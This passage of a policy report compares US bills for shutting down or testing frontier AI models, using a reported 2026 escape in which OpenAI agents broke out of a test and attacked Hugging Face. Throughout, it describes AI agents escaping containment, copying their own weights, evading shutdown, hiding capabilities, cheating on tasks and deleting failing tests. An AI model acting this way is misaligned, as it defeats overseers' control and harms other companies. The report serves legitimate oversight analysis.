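According to a New York Times report that Lau and colleagues summarize, Commerce agents spent months investigating whether Megaspeed, a data center company based in Singapore, had smuggled chips, until lawyers for its supplier, Nvidia, contacted them. Commerce handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025 and did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026.

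A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and prosecutors can still pursue a possible crime that is referred to them. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. Nobody has established that they did, but the inquiry shows why the official who can stop a model should have no financial interest in its developer or its suppliers. The FRONTIER Act has conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers but adds none for the secretary.

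### How the Commerce bills measure up

The Senate bill and the original FRONTIER Act have almost opposite strengths on the six capacities.

| Capacity | S. 5616 (2024) | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Mandatory test results before release; nothing on internal use | Verifiers examine internal and public models; Commerce can see their full reports and evidence |
| Staff | $50 million authorized; up to 50 flexible hires; staff on loan from eight agencies | No general budget or special hiring powers |
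| Secure facilities | None specified | None specified |
| Incidents | No duty to report them | Reports within 72 hours; extra assessments on request |
| Response | No round-the-clock desk | No round-the-clock desk |
| Legal power | Could prohibit a release over weapons or cyber risks | Can suspend training, release or internal use over an imminent catastrophic risk |

Congress could combine the earlier bill's staffing provisions with the FRONTIER Act's legal powers. It would also need to define loss of control, fund a response desk and secure facilities, and let Commerce order repairs before a catastrophe is imminent.

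The secretary should also be required to respond to warnings. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary "may" issue an emergency order, and must give reasons for issuing one but not for declining. Congress could require a written decision within 24 hours of a verifier's warning. Otherwise the secretary could ignore a warning while the exclusivity rule prevented every other federal agency from stopping the developer on the same grounds.

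## Should Homeland Security be able to order a shutdown?

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security order an AI company to restrict or shut down a model that had begun pursuing its own goals. The secretary would act through CISA, which already helps companies respond to cyberattacks. The secretary could issue the order after an incident that harmed nobody, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require officials to predict a catastrophe. But the bill excludes incidents during tests, which is when the best-known escapes of 2026 happened. CISA has also lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025 and has little experience judging how models behave.

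### What the AI Kill Switch Act requires

Representative Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote the House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The version that Lieu's office published sets one test for the AI system and another for the company. Developing the system must have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must operate such a system, offer it to others through an online service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

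CISA would have to update these definitions within 90 days and every year after that, so it could lower the thresholds if cheaper models became dangerous. Commerce could not do this under the FRONTIER Act.

Companies would have to keep the technical means to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down completely. CISA would have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version. If a hospital relied on a model to sort emergency calls, for example, switching to a backup might be safer than turning everything off at once.

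A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident. There are four kinds:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The model does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

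The last definition describes misalignment more than loss of control. It specifically includes a model that changes its own safety restrictions or gains unauthorized access to its own weights, but it sets no minimum severity. A coding agent that deleted a failing test instead of fixing the bug might count, even if its user could stop it at any moment, so CISA could receive far more reports than it could read.

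Any of the four would allow the secretary to issue an order after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The sponsors' press release described orders against systems that can cause "catastrophic harm", according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. The bill itself does not require a threat of catastrophe, but an incident must already have occurred, so a frightening test result would not be enough.

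The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and records, and warn users where practicable. CISA would then use an audit, an inspection or another review to check that the company had complied. Violating an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not reply within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order.

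The bill sets no end date for an order and does not specify what a company must prove before restarting a model. The main protection against abuse is that the secretary may require only action "proportionate" to the incident. Unless a court intervened, a hostile secretary could keep a product off the market for months.

The low threshold would help in the earlier example of the self-copying model. The developer was using the model to write software, not testing it, and the model gained access to its own weights without permission. If the developer met the revenue test through its other products, the secretary could order the developer to stop the original model immediately, without having to show that anyone might die.

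### Would the bill have covered the July breach?

In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) used the Hugging Face breach to argue for his bill. But the bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began during a hacking test, so it might not qualify.

The published version is dated 13 July, the last day of the attack on Hugging Face and ten days before Lieu introduced the bill in the House. The public did not yet know that the attackers were OpenAI's agents, so the drafters were probably not thinking of agents escaping from a test.

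OpenAI could argue that its hacking test was structured from start to finish, whatever the agents did. The secretary could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", and that Hugging Face's servers were neither controlled nor part of the test. The secretary's reading makes more sense, because a developer's decision to run a test should not excuse an attack on another company. But the bill does not define "other structured testing" or include the term among the definitions it tells CISA to update, so a judge might have to settle the question.

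The answer would have determined when OpenAI had to tell the government. If the activity an OpenAI team noticed around 26 May was a covered incident, the company's report would have been due by about 10 June, a month before the attack. If the reporting period began only when OpenAI found the stolen credentials on 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public. If the whole episode was a test, OpenAI would not have had to report anything.

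Some exclusion makes sense because researchers deliberately provoke bad behavior in laboratories, and CISA does not need a report every time a model disables a simulated off switch. But Johnson reported that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have occurred over the summer. Congress could keep the exclusion for contained tests and end it as soon as a model reaches a system outside the test.

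The bill could also cover systems that a company does not offer to others, although some reports describe it as covering only those that it does. Offering a system to others is part of the definition of a covered company, so a company that sold nothing would be exempt, however powerful its models were. But once a company qualifies through the products it sells, it must be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could include a prototype that only its employees use. A developer might object that the definition of a covered company repeatedly refers to "such technology", and that this ties the company's duties to the products it sells.

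That dispute would have mattered in the July breach, which OpenAI attributed to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, and a more capable unreleased one. Senator Hawley wrote to OpenAI that an internal model was involved in 95% of the agents' attack activity, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). An order that covered only Sol would have left most of the attack running.

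### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler, who later proposed the American AI Security Act, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September to protect the networks that AI agents enter. Under the bill, NIST would write the standards, not Homeland Security. CISA would help NIST add them to existing federal cybersecurity guidance, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026).

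The standards would cover how an organization can keep a current list of the agents on its systems, verify who built and runs each one, watch for agents that exceed their limits, and revoke their access. Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply these safeguards when they buy and use agents. Other organizations could adopt them voluntarily.

A company that knew which agents it had approved would find it easier to spot an intruder. Identity checks would be less useful against an agent using a stolen employee password, because the agent would look like the employee. The company would have to notice that the account was behaving strangely. It could then block the agent from its own network, but nobody would gain the power to make the developer turn the agent off.

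### What the Senate subcommittee heard

Hawley's 30 September hearing was subtitled "Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Rogue AI*, 2026), but much of the discussion was about who should pay for damage. The five witnesses came from research groups, a university and a security company, and none came from the Department of Homeland Security.

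Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, gave the testimony most relevant to Homeland Security. He wanted Congress to update the laws on sharing cybersecurity information and give infrastructure operators a clearer federal contact during attacks (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

One of Gaudette's examples was an attempted break-in at a water company in Monterrey, Mexico. The attacker's AI system identified the network that runs the industrial equipment and quickly tried thousands of passwords, but the company had replaced the default ones. He said many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks well. This is a strong argument for a well-staffed CISA, although a human attacker was using the AI in Monterrey.

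An investigator might face a great deal of evidence. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation that led to the July breach. He also warned that companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems because people often cannot supervise so much activity in detail (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). CISA would have the same problem in verifying that a company had obeyed a shutdown order.

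The senators did not unite behind Homeland Security, even though their committee oversees it. Blumenthal instead promoted a bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

Even supporters of a kill switch have not settled on one agency for every task. Americans for Responsible Innovation backs Lieu's bill, but its policy chief, Morgan Plummer, told a House committee on 2 December that developers should report serious incidents to "any relevant federal regulators" (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

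### CISA's expertise, staff and standing

CISA's main advantage is that it already works with the people an AI incident could hurt. Senator Elissa Slotkin said at a November hearing that CISA had identified a threat to water systems in July and briefed states, including Michigan. An AI laboratory could tell a utility what a model could do, but might not know whom to call there.

CISA knows less about the models. In May 2026, CISA, the NSA and agencies from four allied countries published guidance on adopting AI agents (CISA, 2026). In the October practices, CISA, the NSA and CAISI urge developers to adopt "shut down policies" for both models and tests, to search for places where agents could leave notes for each other, and to avoid relying only on AI to monitor AI.

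This advice is mostly about the systems around a model. To apply Lieu's bill, CISA would also have to judge whether a model had hidden an intention or pursued a goal of its own. CAISI could help because the secretary must consult Commerce before issuing an order, but the bill does not mention CAISI.

CISA had not replaced its chief AI officer by May, more than four months after she left, and did not get initial access to Anthropic's Mythos model when other agencies did, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

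By November, CISA had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, according to figures cited in MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. AFCEA reported that the White House wants to cut the agency's budget by a net total of more than $385 million, to $2.49 billion in fiscal 2027, and eliminate 867 positions, leaving 2,865. Some of the positions to be eliminated are probably already vacant. Even the reduced budget would be about 250 times what CAISI receives, though most of it pays for ordinary cybersecurity.

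The proposed cuts would weaken CISA where it is most useful. They would remove 120 of the 145 positions in the program that manages CISA's partnerships, according to MeriTalk. They would also reduce the agency's network of security advisers and its training for infrastructure operators, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Congress that CISA could not set up information-sharing agreements without the partnership staff (Federal News Network's *CISA cyber partnerships face ‘standstill’ amid cuts* (2026)).

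Congress has not enacted these cuts, and some officials want to rebuild CISA. In May, the agency planned to hire more than 300 people. In June, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said the department would restore parts of the agency, according to GovCIO Media's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities*. A Democratic committee aide said incoming House Democrats may try to reverse cuts to federal agencies and speed up the hiring of cybersecurity staff (MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*).

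CISA's relationship with Trump may be harder to repair. A person familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that the president associates the agency with its former director Chris Krebs, who vouched for the security of the 2020 election. CISA has had no confirmed director in Trump's second term. At his November hearing, the nominee, Michael LoSapio of the software company Palantir, would not commit to seeking more money or staff.

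Blumenthal said LoSapio had "disqualified" himself by showing a lack of independence from the White House, according to CyberScoop's *Dems call CISA nominee ‘disqualified’ after nomination hearing*. If the current Senate doesn't confirm him, the Democratic majority that takes over in January probably won't either. An acting director could still carry out Lieu's bill, but might have less influence in a dispute with the White House over shutting down a major company's model.

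| Capacity | CISA today | With the AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Voluntary reviews with other agencies | Subpoenas and inspections; no required testing before release |
| Staff | Experts in network security; nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025 | No new money or hiring powers |
| Secure facilities | No announced site for testing frontier models | None specified |
| Incidents | Voluntary reports on AI | Reports within 15 days; power to investigate |
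| Response | Leads federal help for victims of cyberattacks | Adds emergency orders, but no AI specialists on call |
| Legal power | Can direct civilian agencies, not private companies | Can order a shutdown after an incident outside testing |

### Copies that a shutdown order cannot reach

The most obvious objection to a kill switch is that a company can switch off only what it controls. Like an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, a shutdown order could stop the original self-copying model but not its copies at the three cloud companies. Fining the developer $20 million a day would not help, because the developer could not delete files on other companies' machines.

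Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have the same problem from the day they are released. The bill refers to access through a programming interface, a hosted service or a similar mechanism, so it might not cover a developer that offered its models only as downloads.

Lieu's answer is to start with the systems already causing trouble. He told CNBC in August that Congress should pass the bill this year because advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights to itself, so it can normally turn the model off. A supporter quoted by Lieu's office says no law currently guarantees that developers can do even this.

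This is a good answer for a case like the July breach, in which OpenAI could shut down its own agents once it understood what they were doing. It becomes weaker as models get better at copying themselves. An early order might stop a model before it spread, but the secretary cannot act on an incident nobody has reported, and the 15-day reporting deadline gives a model ample time to copy itself elsewhere. Congress could shorten the deadline to a few hours for escapes.

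The bill's duty to preserve weights and records would at least help investigators recognize the copies. A large cloud company might have to obey an order if it sold access to the same model and earned enough from it, but a small hosting company would not. Congress could close this gap by letting the secretary order any American company to isolate a copy on its servers, with a judge's approval if the company objected. The secretary would still need the German authorities' help with copies in Germany.

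## Should the Energy Department test models before release?

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make developers take part in an Energy Department testing program before releasing their most capable models. It describes loss of control in more detail than the Commerce and Homeland Security bills do, and the Energy Department has better facilities for dangerous tests than either of those departments. But a developer that cooperated could release a model that failed every test. The Energy Department also knows much more about nuclear weapons than about how AI models behave.

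### What developers would have to do

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on 29 September 2025, about ten months before the Hugging Face breach. The Energy Department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the program. It would cover any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including one that had only begun the training run. The energy secretary could propose a different threshold, but it would take effect only if a joint resolution approving it became law.

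The secretary could demand whatever the program needed, including a model's code, weights, training data and details of its design. A developer that refused could not release the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Unlike the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, this bill sets no maximum fine.

The department would then test how likely the model was to cause various kinds of harm and give the developer a formal report. The developer would not have to fix anything. Nothing in the bill's text makes a release depend on the results, although Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* refers to "pre-market approvals". Hawley presented the bill as a way to inform Congress and the public, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*.

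Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) agrees that the bill gives the department no formal oversight of developers, but argues that the required disclosures and fines amount to "a de facto regulatory scheme". The bill's text supports that concern. It sets no deadline for testing and no limit on how often the secretary can ask for more information, so a hostile secretary could delay a release with repeated requests.

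### How the bill defines loss of control

The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as any of seven kinds of behavior. Some are clearly serious, such as a model that "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms" or changes its safety constraints without authorization. Others are very broad, covering any model that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming" or "operates beyond the scope intended" by the people who designed or run it. Only the seventh, a catch-all for unpredictable behavior, requires the model to be "harmful to humanity".

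A chatbot that wrote 600 words when its user asked for 500 would meet this definition. Such a broad definition is less of a problem in S. 2938, which uses it only to guide testing, than in the AI Kill Switch Act, under which an incident can lead to a shutdown order. The department would still need to rank incidents by severity, or its reports could count a chatbot that exceeded a word limit alongside a model that disabled its off switch.

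The bill separately defines "scheming behavior" as deceiving designers or operators, for instance by hiding what a model can do. It also lists self-replication among the abilities that the department must analyze for Congress. S. 2938 therefore names the risk more directly than the FRONTIER Act, which leaves loss of control undefined, or the AI Kill Switch Act, which defines it only as pursuing an unintended goal.

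### The plan for permanent oversight

Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, based on the test results. The secretary would recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically. The plan would also include proposals for any new office, agency or extra funding needed, so the Energy Department might recommend that another agency take over.

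The schedule is tight. If the program began on day 90, it would have about nine months to design tests, run them and draw conclusions. Britain's AI Security Institute took five months to build a single simulated network. The secretary would update the plan every year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Under a separate clause, the program would propose ways to prevent or manage "artificial superintelligence", which the bill defines as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people in most domains and potentially modify itself to escape control. The options may include "potential nationalization", in which the government would take ownership of AI companies or their systems.

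The nationalization clause would only require the department to describe the option to Congress, and would not let it take over a company. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), which criticizes a later draft with the same program, objects to the department studying nationalization at all. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), by MIRI, a research group that campaigns against building superintelligence, welcomes the clause as a sign that the sponsors take the danger seriously.

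### The bill's prospects

S. 2938 has made little progress. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed its latest action as the referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and LegiPlex listed no House companion bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, became a co-sponsor in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026). That month she also included the testing program in her own discussion draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, according to her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

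The sponsors cited the summer's incidents when they asked Senate leaders for a vote in September, writing that attacks by rogue agents had removed "lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). But Senate leaders were already negotiating a different bill, which would let the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' products, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026).

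S. 2938 appears to have received no vote, and it will lapse on 3 January. If its sponsors reintroduce it, it will probably go back to the Commerce Committee, which Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, is in line to chair. Her October framework relies on NIST to set standards for frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

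A narrower House bill might have a better chance. The ATOMIC Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy introduced in July 2026, would have the department test models only for nuclear risks. It would apply to developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act*, 2026).

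The ATOMIC Act also uses the phrase "loss of control", but it refers to nuclear weapons, material or facilities, not an AI system, according to Deseret News (2026). The bill covers scheming by a model if it relates to those things. A model that copied itself across three cloud companies would normally fall outside the bill.

### The national laboratories

The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories with more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to Sen. Joe Manchin's 2024 bill, the *Department of Energy AI Act*. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has classified supercomputers. One of them, Venado at Los Alamos, was the 19th fastest computer in the world when it began running OpenAI models for weapons research in August 2025, according to Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado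 Supercomputer*. CAISI has no comparable laboratories, staff or supercomputers of its own.

The NNSA already leads the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to the Department of Energy's *AI*. It started testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

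After a year of these tests, the NNSA and Anthropic began building a classifier, an AI system that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. It was 96% accurate in preliminary testing, and Anthropic now uses it to monitor Claude, according to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*.

This work would be hard to do anywhere else. Testers cannot tell whether a model has revealed a real weapons secret unless they already know the secret, and they cannot store it on an ordinary computer. Experts convened by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, said progress on nuclear risks was hard without specialist knowledge and access to highly classified information.

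Isolated computers would also help with tests for loss of control, because an agent that broke out of its test environment still could not reach the internet. The British institute's July tests lacked this protection.

### Knowing weapons and knowing models

The department's nuclear tests mostly measure what a person could get a model to reveal. A tester looking for scheming has to create a situation in which the model might deceive its operators, then work out why it behaved as it did. Discussing Cantwell's framework, a Democratic aide on the Senate Commerce Committee told Roll Call that tests involving nuclear or biological weapons might need national security expertise, while outside testers might know more about whether agents deceive people or escape.

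In April 2026 the department introduced Mjölnir, a testbed at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for AI used in the energy sector. Utilities and researchers can upload a model, attack it and measure how likely it is to behave unsafely or reveal sensitive data (Edwards, 2026, *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed*). But the tests simulate threats from outside attackers, not from a model with goals of its own.

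Supporters can reply that the laboratories employ computer scientists as well as weapons designers, and that S. 2938 requires the department to arrange independent outside assessments where feasible. The department could bring in specialists from METR or borrow them from CAISI. But the bill provides no new money for this, and the department would have only 90 days to start. The Foundation for American Innovation would rather the government fund CAISI, which already works with the developers and the laboratories, than build a second testing program.

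### A department that promotes AI

The Energy Department leads the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created in November 2025 to double the productivity of American research within a decade, largely by using AI. The department has signed agreements with 24 organizations, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, and offered $293 million for research projects, Edwards reported. Idaho National Laboratory is working with Nvidia to demonstrate an autonomous nuclear reactor run by AI, according to POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines*.

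The NNSA has also asked companies and universities to help it develop "self-improving AI models" for physics and engineering. S. 2938 would make the department assess whether AI that automates AI development is dangerous, so it could end up judging a technology it was helping to build. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 over a similar conflict.

The department does have its own reason to be careful, since it cannot safely use an unreliable model on weapons or reactors. Its partnerships also give its scientists direct experience with the models. S. 2938 would not let the department approve or block releases, so the department would have less power to favor a partner than Commerce would under the FRONTIER Act. It could still tone down a report about a company whose models it relied on. The outside assessments would be a better safeguard if the bill required them in every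 case and made the department publish their conclusions.

### A new place to steal weights

Anyone who stole a frontier model's weights could run a copy that its developer could not switch off. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that sending weights to the Energy Department would create a new target for foreign spies. It points to 159 successful intrusions into the department's systems between 2010 and 2014, and to the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which Russian intelligence got into the business networks of the department and the NNSA. In July 2025, foreign hackers breached the Kansas City campus that makes about 80% of the non-nuclear parts for American nuclear weapons.

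These failures are serious, but a breach of a business network is weak evidence about the security of a classified one. Companies have been breached too, and Los Alamos already runs OpenAI models on a classified network, which presumably holds some of OpenAI's weights. But CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* warns that even the existing partnerships give attackers more targets, because sensitive data passes between organizations with uneven security.

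The department may not need to hold a model's weights. S. 2938 allows but does not require the secretary to request them, so officials could test the model on the developer's own secure computers. Testing there would make it harder to keep a classified test secret from the company. The bill has no security standard for weights the department collects and no protection for trade secrets. The ATOMIC Act provides for "secure access" and protects proprietary information.

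### Incident reports and legal powers

According to Biometric Update, Daniel Ho of Stanford University has argued that testing before deployment is important but "not enough", and that the government should also collect reports of what goes wrong afterwards. S. 2938 defines an "adverse AI incident" but does not require developers to report one. On the six capacities, the department's strengths and weaknesses are almost the reverse of CISA's.

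| Capacity | Energy Department today | With S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Tests models with developers' cooperation | Can demand code, data and weights |
| Staff | Over 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers; model testing centers on nuclear risk | No new money or hiring powers |
| Secure facilities | Classified laboratories and supercomputers | Adds a classified testing program |
| Incidents | No duty on AI developers to report | No duty on AI developers to report |
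| Response | No announced desk for AI incidents | No such requirement |
| Legal power | None over AI developers | Can bar releases by developers that don't cooperate, but not stop a dangerous model |

### Would testing before release have caught the July breach?

The release ban would not have applied to the prototype that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, because S. 2938 defines deployment as giving access to a model "outside the custody of the developer", and OpenAI never planned to give that kind of access to the prototype.

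The duty to take part in the program is broader. If the prototype's training passed the computing threshold, the secretary could have demanded its weights, although OpenAI might have argued that a research model was not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". But the secretary would have needed to know the prototype existed, and the bill does not require developers to announce new models. MIRI identified this gap in November 2025, eight months before the breach, and suggested requiring disclosure before training and internal use. In September 2026, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the Senate to have models examined before both internal and external deployment.

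The attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that the department could have tested before its release. Testers might have noticed Sol's tendency to cheat, as METR did in June. They could have warned OpenAI, but they would have had no power to delay the release over what they found.

Even thorough tests might not have predicted what so many agents would do together when many of them had impossible tasks. A tester who gave one agent a task it could complete would probably not have seen similar behavior.

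The agents also escaped during one of OpenAI's own tests. A department test on an isolated computer would have kept them from reaching Hugging Face, but developers would still test their models on their own networks first. To prevent another escape of this kind, Congress would need to extend the bill to internal use and let the department set containment rules for the companies' tests.

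## How has Congress created agencies for new technological risks?

Congress could also create a new agency for loss of control, an option that the Energy Department might recommend under S. 2938. This would probably take longer than it sounds, because Congress built six earlier agencies largely from existing offices, and the government has only a small office for AI. Because of the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Congress probably could not stop a president from firing the new agency's leaders.

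### Six agencies

| Agency | Trigger | Time from trigger to statute | Form | Main powers at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission (1946) | Atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | 1 year | Five-member commission | Owned nuclear material and weapons plants; controlled nuclear information |
| Federal Aviation Agency (1958) | Grand Canyon collision, 1956 | 2 years | Independent agency with one administrator | Certified aircraft and pilots; managed the airspace |
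| Consumer Product Safety Commission (1972) | National report on household injuries, 1970 | 2 years | Five-member commission | Could set product standards, ban products and order recalls |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1974) | Criticism of the Atomic Energy Commission's two roles; energy crisis, 1973 | 1 year from the crisis; 20 from the law that created both roles | Five-member commission | Licensed and inspected civilian reactors |
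| Department of Homeland Security (2002) | September 11 attacks, 2001 | 1 year | Cabinet department | Ran border security, aviation security and disaster relief |
| CISA (2018) | Theft of federal personnel records, disclosed in 2015 | 3 years | Agency inside Homeland Security with one director | Helped defend civilian agencies' networks; advised companies |

Only the Federal Aviation Agency and Homeland Security followed disasters of the kind they were supposed to prevent. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) followed the atomic bombings, but the United States had carried those out deliberately, and Congress was deciding who should control a proven weapon. Congress created the product safety commission in response to a steady toll of injuries. A 1970 national study had estimated that accidents with household products killed 30,000 Americans a year. Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission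 (NRC) more than four years before the accident at Three Mile Island, the country's worst at a commercial reactor.

Even in aviation, the government began planning before the crashes that led Congress to act. President Eisenhower appointed a retired general, Edward Curtis, to study the future of air traffic control in February 1956, four months before two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower*. Curtis recommended an independent aviation agency in May 1957. Congress acted only after two more collisions, both between military and civilian aircraft, in the spring of 1958. *Air Law*, a legal commentary on the resulting act, credits these crashes with convincing Congress that it needed to act immediately. Eisenhower signed the law that August, and Curtis's plan probably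 helped Congress move so fast.

All six agencies opened quickly, largely because they took over existing staff or programs. The AEC received the laboratories and factories of the Manhattan Project, which had built the atomic bomb, and Homeland Security combined 22 agencies. CISA existed as soon as President Trump signed the law, and the other five opened within about seven months.

These agencies still had problems after they opened. The Federal Aviation Agency had to update safety standards that were decades old, according to today's Federal Aviation Administration. In December 1960, two years after the agency opened, two airliners collided over New York City. The agency then set a speed limit near airports and required pilots to report broken navigation equipment. The product safety commission did not issue its first standard under its founding act until 1976. The standard covered swimming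 pool slides, and a court struck down part of it two years later. In 2003, Congress's auditors added the effort to combine Homeland Security's many parts into one department to their list of high-risk government programs, and parts of that work stayed on the list for two decades.

An AI agency built around CAISI would start with far fewer employees than the Federal Aviation Agency, which had 40,000 by early 1961. A new agency might open within months of the law creating it, but hiring testers and building secure facilities could take years.

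### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

When Congress created the AEC in 1946, there was no private nuclear industry to regulate, because the government owned the nuclear material and the factories and kept the technical information secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies build and run reactors. According to the NRC's short history of nuclear regulation, the act directed the AEC "to encourage widespread participation" in the peaceful use of atomic energy and to write rules to protect the public from radiation. The AEC also continued to make nuclear weapons.

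The AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements that would hold back the industry's growth, according to the NRC's *History*. This proved difficult in 1956, when the AEC's own committee of safety experts found too little evidence that a reactor proposed for a site near Detroit could operate there without endangering the public. The AEC let construction begin anyway and at first withheld the committee's report. The following year, Congress responded by requiring the AEC to publish such reports. The reactor began running in 1963, and some of its fuel melted in 1966, although nobody was hurt.

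The Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that the AEC's decision was legal. The company still had to prove that the reactor was safe before it could operate. But the AEC wanted the project to succeed because it was trying to show that private companies could build advanced reactors, so critics had good reason to doubt that it had weighed the experts' warning fairly.

These doubts grew in the early 1970s, when public hearings revealed that some of the AEC's own specialists thought its rules for emergency cooling systems were too weak. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC. The new NRC took over regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration, now part of the Energy Department, took over research and weapons. Safety was one reason for the change, and another was that President Nixon wanted a single agency to develop new sources of energy after the 1973 oil embargo.

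The split removed the conflict between promotion and safety, but it didn't guarantee good regulation. The NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory staff and many of its habits. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission sharply criticized the NRC and recommended replacing its five commissioners with a single administrator. President Carter kept the five commissioners but in 1980 gave the chairman power to act alone in a reactor emergency.

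Congress dealt with a similar conflict in aviation without creating another agency. After a ValuJet crash killed 110 people in 1996, it amended the law to make safety and security the FAA's highest priorities. Congress could do the same for the Commerce Department or the Energy Department at little cost. But ranking two duties offers weaker protection than separating them, because the same official is still responsible for both.

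### How CISA grew out of an existing office

CISA's origins go back to the Homeland Security Act of 2002, which moved several offices working on cyber threats and critical infrastructure into the new Department of Homeland Security from the FBI, the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and elsewhere. In 2007 the department placed most of this work in the vaguely named National Protection and Programs Directorate.

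In 2018 Congress turned the directorate into an agency and renamed it CISA. The directorate's head, Chris Krebs, became CISA's director without a new appointment, and most of its staff kept doing the same work. In January 2019, two months after the law passed, CISA issued its first emergency directive, which ordered civilian agencies to check whether hackers were redirecting their internet traffic. CISA could act so soon because Congress had given Homeland Security the power to issue such directives in 2015.

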